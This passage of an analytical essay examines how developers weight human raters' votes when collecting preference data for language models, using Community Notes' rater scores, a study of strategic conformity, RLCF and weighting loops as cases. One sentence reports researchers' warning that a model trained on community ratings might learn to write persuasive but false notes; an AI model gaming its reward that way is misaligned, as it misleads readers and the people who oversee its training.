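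No member of such a group should count for more because of a good record. Weights can still help restore representation. If a minority makes up 40 percent of the public but only 20 of 100 raters, giving each of those 20 about 2.7 votes restores its share. Reliability weights do the opposite. On a representative panel that splits 60 to 40, they would cut the minority's share to the same 11 percent, undoing the careful sampling. This can wrong both the minority raters and the people they represent, who lose their share in a decision because they disagreed with it.

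Equal votes can be unfair too. If the developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, votes for the full answer have no effect. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose on one issue can win on others, but here the two raters who like full answers lose every contested comparison.

### Do the recommendations work?

Coyne recommends that developers divide rating into separate questions and choose the purpose that fits each one. To judge factual accuracy, they need evidence from knowledgeable people, and to judge offensiveness, they need evidence about the community's standards. To decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, they need authority. He leaves style mainly to the designers, since there is no correct tone and the product belongs to them.

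Length is largely a matter of style, so on this account a company that openly wants brief answers does not wrong the two raters. But it would act wrongly if it claimed the result reflected what users want. Coyne calls such a claim misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for a model's behaviour seem to shift from the company to its raters.

The argument from ownership is weaker when style determines who can use an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison where a user asks about Schrödinger's cat and the two responses explain it at different levels of difficulty. A physicist may see this as a difference in style, but a beginner may understand only one of the responses.

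Raters can also find it hard to separate the questions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgements of a response's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of its overall quality. A separate question about accuracy might therefore still measure raters' preference for brief answers. However, Coyne cites a study in which ratings of separate aspects were more useful than overall ratings. A developer could test whether length affects accuracy ratings by asking raters to compare the accuracy of responses that contain the same facts at different lengths.

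Even if the separation works, two problems remain. First, somebody has to decide how much accuracy counts against tact when they conflict. Coyne correctly replies that this decision can itself be a matter of extension, evidence or authority, but he doesn't say which. Second, he rules out both agreement scores and the designers' own labels as checks on raters who exercise authority. Without some other check, a representative who clicks at random keeps a full vote.

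### What votes alone can't reveal

A developer who wants to discount errors but keep tastes has to tell them apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes between two responses are not enough to do this. With a vote for A counted as +1 and a vote for B as −1, let $m$ be the average vote one person would give over many fresh judgments of the same comparison. The share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$, where $\mu$ is the population's average $m$. The votes don't reveal $\tau$, the variance of $m$ between people, or how many people have no preference and pick a response only because they must.

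Three very different populations could therefore produce the 60 to 40 split on length:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the brief answer 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick the brief answer, 40% always the full one | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick the brief answer, 80% have no preference and flip a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

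A developer with only the votes sees the same data in all three cases, however many votes it collects. Asking the same people again separates lasting disagreement from wavering, because

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives two different answers. Repeats don't show whether a person who wavers has a weak preference or none. Letting raters decline to choose does, provided that they use the option honestly.

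A developer who wants an answer for each comparison needs many judgements. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes per comparison and up to 64 repeats. Their guarantee is conservative, but with the simulation's settings it would require about 9,000 repeated judgements to classify a single comparison with 95 percent confidence. MultiPref has four votes per comparison. In practice, a developer would have to pool many comparisons of one kind, such as all those between responses of different lengths, and assume that they are alike.

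As described earlier, repeats also don't distinguish people with a lasting taste from people who remember their answers or firmly believe something false. Saravanan and colleagues accept that lasting disagreement isn't always worth preserving.

### Reasons and checkable facts

Asking raters for reasons can expose a false belief. A developer can check a reason such as "Zuma is the president", whereas "I wanted more detail" only expresses a preference. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applies this idea to a task in which raters decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The raters first gave labels with explanations and later judged whether the explanations supported the labels. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who chose it approved their own explanations for it.

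This catches slips that people recognise on a second look. It would miss the rater who believes in President Zuma, because he would approve his own explanation, so someone still has to check the claims. Writing reasons also takes time. *EVADE* (2025) explores using language models to write and check the explanations, but a model can supply only a possible reason for a vote, which may not be the rater's own.

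In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts, many of them about religion, language or regional customs. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and explained why. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more raters, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that most of the raters accepted.

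That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses. If they had accepted responses at that rate at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have given the same result. The figure does show that people often find more than one response acceptable when they don't have to choose just one. The evidence that they shared a cultural or practical outlook has to come from the reasons, some of which Chua and colleagues found to be coherent defences of the discarded responses.

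The developer could also test the five raters in the example on checkable facts, using pairs of equal length in which one response contains a plain error. The two who like full answers should do as well as the rest. Weights based on these pairs would then be equal, and the full answer would keep its 40 percent. If the two did badly, the developer would have a reason to trust them less on facts, but not on length.

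### How much disagreement is taste?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases in which raters had only ties or slight preferences, they found disputes on 39 percent of comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disputes and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per comparison. Length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes.

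The researchers inferred these causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. The responses can't show whether a rater clicked carelessly, and anyone looking for a reason to prefer one response will usually find a difference in length or layout. The study is therefore stronger evidence that taste could explain most disputes than that it does.

Even so, it raises a doubt about RGPO, which Huang and colleagues trained on the same two datasets. They argue that simple aggregation would give too much weight to unreliable judgements, and cite the spread of estimated reliability scores as evidence. But some of that spread may come from raters' taste for longer or shorter answers. RGPO then discards many of the comparisons on which raters disagree and gives others less weight.

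Some disagreement comes from carelessness, even on subjective tasks. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because people still misread instructions and lose concentration. They asked 86 people whether certain questions called for an opinion or a value judgement, and removed six who failed a control question. Agreement among the other 80 was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, although a single control question can't catch everyone who isn't paying attention.

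People may also have no preference to report. One PRISM user scored a neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that the reply looked balanced to the user at one moment and evasive at the other. The paper warns that methods designed to respect different values can preserve such ratings, which depend on what came to mind at the time.

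Checking raters for carelessness only on comparisons with a clear winner, as described earlier, also avoids penalising them for their taste. The two raters who like full answers would be right on every comparison where all five raters agree.

Stricter instructions are a less promising remedy. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers classifying television programmes by violence worked hard to get raters to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. Raters asked to pick the more "helpful" response may not know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own taste, and Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement in published studies. The psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice may also have disagreed partly because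 they interpreted the scale differently.

### Keeping groups apart

Instead of deciding whose taste should prevail, a developer can train more than one reward model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a personal reward of the form

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y).$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a short list of numbers that describes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta_i$ is a list of the same length that says how much person $i$ cares about each. Everyone's votes help to learn $\psi$, so each person's own votes only have to determine $\theta_i$. In LLaMA 7B, an older open model, the internal description of a response has 4,096 numbers, while the 227 raters in MultiPref gave an average of about 184 votes each. That is far too few votes to estimate 4,096 values for each person, but it might be enough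 to estimate ten.

Personal models still need some votes from every user, and a newcomer has none. These models learn people's errors along with their tastes, so the user who believes that Zuma is president would get a reward model that favours "Jacob Zuma". A personal model may have little to learn from a user whose scores swing between 54 and 87.

Park and colleagues also analyse reward models for clusters of similar people. These need fewer votes from each person, but they fit nobody exactly, and clusters based on nationality or ethnicity can fit badly. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 73 percent of young Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, the Malays and indigenous peoples of Malaysia, so a single model of Malay opinion would misrepresent many of those who did not.

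Scoring raters within groups can preserve a minority's taste and still identify careless raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence while allowing groups to have different correct labels. In the example, the two who like full answers always agree with each other, so within their own group they would look as accurate as the other three. But the developer must find the right groups. Three people who copy from one source also agree with each other, and a method that treated them as a group with its own taste would accept their shared mistakes as correct.

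A group model can also reintroduce the majority's standard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for cultural minorities but gives a minority's choice less weight when a global model strongly favours the response the minority rejected. The rationale is that large disagreements are more likely to be noise. This is plausible for a careless rater, but a group's strongest disagreements with everyone else are also a good reason to build it a separate model.

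If the developer wants one chatbot for everybody, it can learn separate rewards and combine them under a stated rule. Suppose the three raters give a brief answer a reward of 4, a medium one 2 and a full one 0, and the other two give the reverse. The brief answer has the highest average reward, 2.4, compared with 2 for the medium one. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would choose the medium answer, since everyone gives it 2 and each of the other answers gets a 0 from someone. Park and colleagues study a family of such rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory.

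An explicit rule lets outsiders see and criticise the choice, but it requires the developer to compare one person's rewards with another's. Pairwise comparisons show only the differences between rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula assigns larger differences to people who choose more consistently. Averaging the rewards without rescaling them therefore gives consistent people more influence, as a reliability weight would.

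Another option is to train a single model to record how divided raters are. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Their own models, which predict a range of rewards for each response, were better at recognising disputed comparisons. The developer then knows where people disagree, but still has to decide what the chatbot should do in those cases.

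The most modest alternative is to use credibility scores only for factual questions. A rater's record on South African politics would affect how much their vote counts on who is president, but all votes on response length would count equally. The developer would need to ask at least two questions per comparison, have a way to combine the answers, and know which questions are factual. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If the developer accepts only 1957, raters who answer 1963 will lose credibility over a difference in historical outlook.

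## How raters responded to a credibility score on Community Notes

Raters may vote differently once they know that a score depends on their votes. The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, where volunteers rate notes on social media posts rather than responses from a language model. The programme began on Twitter (now X) in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and it publishes its ratings.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

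A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a short note that adds context. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes and 7,544 people rated them. An early version of the system recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. The journalism organisation Poynter (2022) reported that by March 2022, Twitter had introduced an algorithm that takes raters' viewpoints into account.

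The algorithm uses matrix factorization, which explains each rating by a few hidden numbers for the rater and the note:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\,g_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. $\mu$ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and $h_u$ reflects how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $g_n$, so their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's broad helpfulness.

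The program infers which side a rater is on by searching for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory essay, points out that the penalties are unequal, so the program attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before crediting a note with broad helpfulness.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5, every rater's $h$ is zero, and $f$ is 0.5 for raters on the majority side and −0.5 for raters on the minority side. Ninety majority raters call a note helpful, and ten minority raters call it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties, a $g$ of 1 and an $i$ of 0 fit all the ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Ninety of the 100 raters also call a second note helpful, but this time they include 90 percent of each side. The best fit for the second note is a $g$ of 0 and an $i$ of 0.4.

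*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a note becomes Helpful, and appears under the post, if its $i$ is at least 0.40. A note with an $i$ below −0.05 is Not Helpful, and notes in between stay hidden and need more ratings. The second note would therefore appear and the first would not, although both have the same share of support, so consensus on Community Notes differs from a majority vote.

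### The rater helpfulness score

Community Notes scores its raters as well as its notes. In September 2024, a page of the official guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gave this formula:

$$\text{rater helpfulness} = \frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

The variable $t$ is the number of valid ratings a person has made, and $s$ is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The penalty term $h$ counts the person's helpful ratings on notes that other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse.

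A rating is valid only if the rater made it before anyone could know the outcome. It must come before the note first becomes Helpful or Not Helpful, and within 48 hours of the note's creation, because the programme publishes its rating data after that. If the note later switches between these statuses, ratings made before the latest switch can count. The note must also end up with one of these statuses, or the rating has no effect on $s$ or $t$. For notes created before May 18, 2022, only the first five ratings can be valid.

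Late ratings still help determine a note's status, but they can't improve the rater's score. This stops people from building a good record by rating old notes whose outcomes they can look up, though they can still guess how a new note will turn out.

The algorithm uses the scores in a second round of note scoring. To take part in that round, a rater needs at least ten ratings, at least one of them valid, and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. Raters who have written notes must also have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and their notes must have an average $i$ of at least 0.05.

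The helpfulness score produces only two weights, although the guide describes this as giving more weight to good raters. The second round ignores raters who score below 0.66 and counts all others equally. Luck can easily put someone on the wrong side of this threshold. A rater who matches 75 percent of outcomes in the long run has about a one in five chance of scoring below 0.66 after 20 valid ratings. For someone with only one valid rating, the result depends entirely on that rating.

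The harassment penalty is severe. A rater who has matched 14 of 20 outcomes has a score of 0.70, and rating one abusive note as helpful reduces it to 0.20. A rater with 60 matches out of 75 would still have a score of 0.67 after the same mistake.

The Community Notes code published by August 2025 keeps the formula but varies the penalty. The penalty for a helpful rating is 10 if the note only just qualifies as abusive, and it rises in proportion to the note's harassment score. According to the Community Notes repository, X (formerly Twitter) exports the code whenever it deploys an update. The guide described these scores as a simple first approach, so the rules may have changed again since then.

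### Rating Impact

In September 2022, Twitter announced a second score, Rating Impact, which controls who may write notes. New contributors would start at zero and could write once they reached five. Perez (2022) explains in *Twitter is making its crowdsourced fact-checks visible* that contributors gain points when their rating agrees with a note's eventual status and lose points when it conflicts. A Writing Impact score covers the notes themselves, and writers lose the right to submit more if at least three of their latest five end up with Not Helpful status.

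The two rater scores use the same kind of evidence. The helpfulness score determines whether a person's ratings count in the second round, and Rating Impact determines whether that person may write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied how behaviour changed after Rating Impact was introduced. They suspected that contributors who wanted to write notes would rate other notes to match the outcome they expected, and that this would most affect people with minority views.

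### What changed after the new score

X publishes the ratings but not the raters' positions on the viewpoint scale, so Alimohammadi and colleagues estimated the positions with X's code. For each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they ran it on all the ratings up to that week. They used October 1, 2022 as the dividing line to give the new rules time to take effect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
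| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from zero | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between alignment and rating, 1,202 continuing users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

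The correlation in the third row is between each rating and $f_u g_n$, the alignment between the rater and the note. At 0.79, people mostly approved of notes from their own side and rejected notes from the other. When the correlation fell to 0.53, viewpoint predicted their ratings considerably less well. The researchers shuffled the ratings at random between the two periods 1,000 times and rarely got such a large fall (p = 0.004). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but any other lasting change made that autumn could have produced the same result.

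Another comparison covered 1,052 people who were already active before the change, using their ratings from the 12 weeks before and after it. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters' (95 percent interval 0.8 to 14.3 points). Their total number of ratings rose by about 14 percent relative to other raters', although this increase wasn't statistically significant. Minority raters therefore seem to have moved to other topics, or seen different posts, without becoming less active.

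The results for controversial notes depend on which topics count as controversial. Alimohammadi and colleagues included politics, war, crime, health, the economy and the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo, but not climate or artificial intelligence. Their main topic classifier assigned no topic to 64 percent of notes. When it did assign one, it matched either of two alternative classifiers based on language models only about 11 percent of the time.

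The share of ratings on controversial topics fell with all three classifiers, by 4 percentage points with the main one and by 22 and 29 points with the others. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

The result for Helpful notes depends on how controversy is defined. On controversial topics, the share of posts whose first note became Helpful doubled, while on other topics it more than tripled. The gap widened by an estimated 8.8 points in the first 12 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 16.1. If the 20 percent of notes with the most extreme $g$ are counted as controversial instead, the Helpful share for controversial notes fell from 14.3 to 8.0 percent. Notes with an extreme $g$ are by definition the ones on which the two sides disagree, so the algorithm is unlikely to rate them Helpful in any period.

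### A model of strategic rating

Alimohammadi and colleagues offer a model of how a credibility score could cause these changes. A rater has a private judgement $r^*$ of a note and expects the system to arrive at a consensus $m$. Apart from random variation, the rater's satisfaction with a report $a$ is

$$U(a) = -\frac{\rho}{2}(a-r^*)^2 - \frac{1-\rho}{2}(a-m)^2.$$

The first term is the cost of misreporting one's judgement and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing with the consensus. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much honesty matters to the rater. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

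$$a^* = \rho\,r^* + (1-\rho)\,m$$

A rater who privately scores a note 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8 will report 0.35 if $\rho$ is 0.75, and 0.65 if $\rho$ is 0.25. The model assumes that $\rho$ does not increase with controversy, so raters conform at least as much on more controversial notes.

If $\rho$ is always 1, matrix factorization recovers the true helpfulness of each note as the numbers of raters and notes grow. But the researchers prove that if raters give any weight to the expected consensus, at least one note's estimate stays wrong however much data the system collects. The proof doesn't establish how many notes are affected or how large the errors are.

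Conformity also shifts the raters' estimated positions. If the majority has positive values of $f$, a rater's expected estimate is approximately

$$\hat f_u = w f_u + c(1-w),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $w$ is an average of $\rho$ that gives more influence to notes with extreme viewpoints. With $w$ at 0.8 and $c$ at 0.4, a rater whose true position is −0.05 gets an estimate of 0.04. The system would place this person on the majority side, and the minority would look smaller than it is.

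The model can reproduce the fall in the minority's share, but its assumption about controversial notes is doubtful. Raters lose points for a rating only if the note becomes Helpful or Not Helpful, and notes that divide the two sides often get neither status. A rater who cares only about points has little reason to lie about such a note, and more reason to skip it and rate one that will probably get a status. This self-interest could explain the move away from controversial topics without anyone rating dishonestly.

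The rise in prediction error is also hard to explain with the model. Suppose private judgements and guesses about the consensus contain equal amounts of independent noise. A rater who gives each a weight of one half then produces reports with half the noise variance of honest ones, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. That should make ratings easier to predict. The programme was growing quickly at the time, and an influx of people with short records would make prediction harder.

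### Other changes that autumn

Twitter announced Rating Impact as part of a larger expansion, in which it would also admit contributors in larger groups and show notes to more people. Digital Trends (2022) quotes a September 7 message in which the programme said that half of US users would start to see notes rated Helpful. Perez reports that the pilot had about 15,000 contributors and that Twitter planned to add around 1,000 a week. On October 6, five days after the date that divides the study's data, Twitter made the notes visible to everyone in the United States.

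Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter closed on October 28. A November report by Poynter (2022) found that contributors wrote an average of 41 notes a day in the five days before the sale and 131 a day afterwards. Dozens of the notes that became public after the sale were about Birdwatch itself. The US midterm elections took place in November. On December 11, according to a message quoted by Social Media Today (2022), Community Notes began letting people everywhere see and rate notes. These events all fell within 12 weeks of October 1.

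Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter also relaxed its definition of a Helpful note at about the time it introduced Rating Impact. Comparing controversial topics with others would remove the effect of this change if it had affected both groups equally. But a lower standard helps notes that narrowly missed the old one, and topics on which people broadly agree may well have had more of those notes.

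The researchers also tested for a sudden change in the distribution of raters' positions and found that its two-peaked pattern became significantly weaker at the dividing line. However, the data were weekly, and the nationwide release of notes came in the first full week after October 1, so the test can't separate the effects of the two events.

Rating Impact may not have been the first reward for agreement. In the programme's first weeks, Poynter (2021) reported that Birdwatch users would eventually have a reputation score that fed into the algorithm. The guide's rules for valid ratings treat notes from before May 18, 2022 differently, which suggests that the rater helpfulness score was in use by about then. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2022) preserves a note from November 7, 2022 that links to the guide's section on filtering ratings by these scores. If filtering began in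 the spring, raters already had some reason to agree with the consensus before the study's dividing line, and the September change would have added the right to write notes as a further reward.

### Early raters and newcomers

Raters' positions are harder to interpret as the programme grows because each position is relative to the rest of the pool. If every $f_u$ rises by the same amount, changes in the notes' $i_n$ can keep all the predictions the same. The location of zero therefore depends on the penalties, which depend on everyone who has rated. When new people join, an existing rater's position can still move, or even cross zero, without that person rating anything further.

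Alimohammadi and colleagues address this by comparing people who were active before October 2022 with those who joined between October and January. A change in the scale should affect both groups. Over that period, early raters moved an average of 0.049 towards the majority, while newcomers hardly moved. This comparison is the study's best evidence that existing raters changed their behaviour, but it is imperfect because anyone who joined in November or December had less time to move.

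The share of early raters on the minority side fell 6.6 percentage points, from 31.4 to 24.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a 2025 version of X's code, the drop was only 3.0 points. Among newcomers, the share stayed close to 50 percent with both versions.

The newcomers' results are hard to reconcile with the conformity explanation. Only they had to earn five points before writing notes, so they should have had the strongest incentive to follow the expected consensus. They may have followed it from their first day, in which case their positions wouldn't change later. But half of them were still on the minority side, and the private views of that half would have had to be even further from the majority's.

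### Conformity or better judgement?

Ratings that depend less on viewpoint could be an improvement. Twitter said it introduced the new process to encourage contributors to write and rate more thoughtfully. A rater who used to reject every note from the other side might begin to check the sources and approve the good ones. The correlation between alignment and rating would then fall, as it would if the rater had started guessing the consensus.

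The correlation might also fall without any change in how people judge a given note, because a rater's viewpoint has less effect on the ratings when notes take less extreme positions. The average distance of notes' viewpoints from zero fell from 0.451 to 0.408, and more of the ratings went to uncontroversial topics.

The early raters' shift gives some support to the conformity explanation. Most of them were on the majority side, so if both sides had become less partisan to the same degree, their average position would have moved slightly towards the minority. It moved towards the majority instead. This could also have happened if mainly minority raters had become less partisan, or because the pool of raters was changing.

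To tell the explanations apart, researchers could compare the ratings with independent fact-checks. If minority raters honestly improved, they should be more likely to approve accurate notes and reject inaccurate ones, even when they expect the consensus to be wrong, whereas raters who conform should follow the expected consensus in those cases. The study has no such outside standard. It proposes another way to weight raters, by how predictable their ratings are given their viewpoints, but better predictions wouldn't settle whether people had been rating honestly.

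In the study's introduction, the researchers claim to show that consensus-based auditing "systematically distorts contributor behavior". Elsewhere they are more cautious, calling their comparisons of controversial and other notes descriptive because the comparisons don't identify the cause. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Behaviour on Community Notes changed after Rating Impact was introduced, and some of the changes match what strategic raters would do, but the programme's expansion could explain much of the pattern.

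The results are even weaker evidence of how paid raters of language models behave. Those raters don't earn the right to write notes, and they usually can't avoid controversial subjects because the developer assigns the items they judge. They would still have a reason to guess what others will choose if the developer tied their pay or future work to agreement. An experiment with such raters could measure how often they would do this.

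### From community ratings to a language model

Community Notes ratings could also become training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Three members of the team worked on Community Notes at X. They call their proposed training method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). An unrelated March 2026 paper uses the same name for training on citations.

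RLCF changes the reward used in ordinary RLHF. The reward model first predicts how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. A program then calculates the $i_n$ those ratings would produce, and training makes drafts with a high $i_n$ more likely.

Suppose a model writes two drafts for the same post. As before, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the two sides have positions of 0.5 and −0.5. The reward model predicts these average ratings:

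| Draft | Majority side | Minority side | Average if 80% of raters are on the majority side | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 |

A reward based on average approval would favour the first draft, but RLCF would favour the second because it appeals equally to both sides.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive but false notes, or converge on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding some drafts for novelty as well as predicted score, and giving raters AI tools that help them check claims.

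X has since allowed AI systems to write notes and introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. Indicator (2025) reported that, despite the arrival of AI writers, contributors produced 26 percent fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. A developer can build an AI writer by instructing an existing model, without training it on any ratings, so the presence of these writers doesn't show that X or anyone else uses RLCF.

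If a developer did use it, a rater's helpfulness score could affect the model by determining whether their ratings are included in the training data. Suppose the minority side's average of 0.4 for the first draft includes ratings from several people who strongly object to notes of that kind. If their helpfulness scores are below 0.66 and the developer excludes their ratings, the remaining minority raters' average might rise to 0.7. With the positions unchanged, the first draft's $i_n$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.35, above the second draft's 0.3. Training would then push the model towards the draft that the excluded people disliked, although no rater had changed their mind.

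A developer could avoid this by training on everyone's ratings, since the public data include them. But if some minority raters had marked notes as helpful only because they expected the consensus to favour those notes, the reward model would still learn from these strategic ratings as if they were sincere.

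## How weights reinforce themselves and entrench raters

When a developer scores raters by their agreement with a weighted consensus, the scores depend on the raters' current weights. The developer combines the votes using those weights, compares each rater's votes with the resulting labels, and uses the comparison to set the weights for the next batch. A rater with a high weight pulls the labels towards her own votes, which tends to raise her score and therefore her next weight.

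*Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) describes an early version of this loop. Its algorithm computes each rater's reliability from the distance between their ratings and the items' current reputations, recomputes the reputations, and repeats until the values converge. A rater who diverges far from the group typically ends up with little weight. The loop gives good raters more influence and improves the labels if the first weights are roughly right, but it can make the error permanent if they are wrong.

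### A rater who decides every label

Suppose one rater has an accuracy of 0.9 and three others have 0.6. Her log-odds weight is 2.20 and theirs are 0.41 each, so she outvotes all three combined and every label is her vote. She therefore agrees with the labels 100 percent of the time, while each of the others agrees with them with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

If the developer sets the next weights from these scores, capping accuracies at 0.99, her weight rises to 4.60 and each of the others' weights falls to 0.32. She can now outvote fourteen such colleagues, up from five, although nobody's actual accuracy has changed.

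The labels are still right 90 percent of the time, so the loop has done little damage yet. But she would score 100 percent at any accuracy. If she grew careless and was right only 60 percent of the time, the labels would be too, and her score would stay the same.

The developer can leave a rater's own vote out of the consensus used to score that rater, or score everyone on questions with known answers. The table gives the expected scores while she still has her original weight of 2.20.

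| Scoring method | Her score if 0.9 accurate | Each other rater | Her score if 0.6 accurate | Each other rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 58% | 100% | 52% |
| Agreement, leaving out the rater's own vote | 62% | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| Known answers | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With her own vote left out, her score depends on her accuracy again. But it is far below 90 percent, because a majority of the other three is right only 65 percent of the time and she loses marks whenever they are wrong. If the developer treated 62 and 58 percent as true accuracies, the three could outvote her, and the labels would be right 86 percent of the time instead of 90. When errors are independent, the developer can correct for this with

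$$a = \frac{s + c - 1}{2c - 1},$$

where $a$ is the rater's accuracy, $s$ is her agreement score and $c$ is the accuracy of the consensus that produced the score. With $s$ at 0.618 and $c$ at 0.648, the formula returns 0.9. The developer needs outside answers to learn $c$, however.

Leaving out a rater's own vote also does nothing for the other three, since she still decides the labels used to score them.

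*Rating through Voting* (2012) describes a method that assesses raters' credibility and calculates items' scores separately. A developer can therefore combine the ratings differently without altering anyone's credibility. But the method doesn't supply outside evidence, so if credibility still comes from agreement among raters, a majority that shares an error will look credible.

The Dawid-Skene method weakens the loop because it gives raters partial credit. When all three colleagues disagree with a rater whose estimated accuracy is 0.90, she gets 0.73 of the credit for a right answer. If the estimated accuracies are correct, her credit averages exactly 0.90. If her true accuracy is 0.6, the first update lowers her estimate only to 0.89, so an overrated rater loses influence slowly.

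### The slower loop through the model

The labels also affect what raters see next when a developer retrains the model during data collection and has raters judge its new responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers describe updating their models about weekly for five weeks and collecting 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from them. They weighted every comparison equally, so their data can't show how credibility weights would change this loop, but a calculation can.

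In the earlier panel, three raters prefer brief answers and two prefer full ones. Suppose length can vary on 60 percent of prompts, and the model gives full answers to those prompts half the time. Two responses then differ in length on 30 percent of comparisons, and, as before, the full answer gets 11 percent of the weighted label. With $\beta$ at 1, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective gives full answers only 11 percent of the time on prompts where length can vary. In the next batch, raters can then choose between lengths on about 12 percent of comparisons.

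The two raters now have fewer chances to disagree, so their scores rise from 70 to 88 percent and the full answer's share of the label recovers to 23 percent. But if the developer starts the second round of training from the latest model, full answers still fall to about 3.5 percent. With equal votes, they would make up 31 percent after two rounds.

The share of full answers doesn't have to decline, and it rises again to 23 percent if the second round starts from the original model. A developer who watched only the agreement scores might still conclude that the raters' tastes had converged, when they agreed only because the model no longer produced different kinds of answers to choose between.

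### Hao and Duan's rule

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid scoring raters against their own consensus. In each round, every rater reports a probability that the first of two responses is preferred. The developer averages the reports under the current weights and trains the model with DPO. It later observes which response customers prefer, recorded as 1 or 0, and updates each weight:

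$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,(1 - \alpha\, e_i^t), \qquad \alpha = \frac23\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

Here $e_i^t$ is rater $i$'s average squared error in round $t$, $N$ is the number of raters and $T$ is the number of rounds. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, the step size $\alpha$ is about 0.12. A rater who always reports 50 percent has an error of 0.25. After 100 updates, that rater's weight is 0.048, while a rater with an error of 0.10 has a weight of 0.300, about six times as much. If the other four raters all have errors of 0.25, the better rater holds 61 percent of the total weight.

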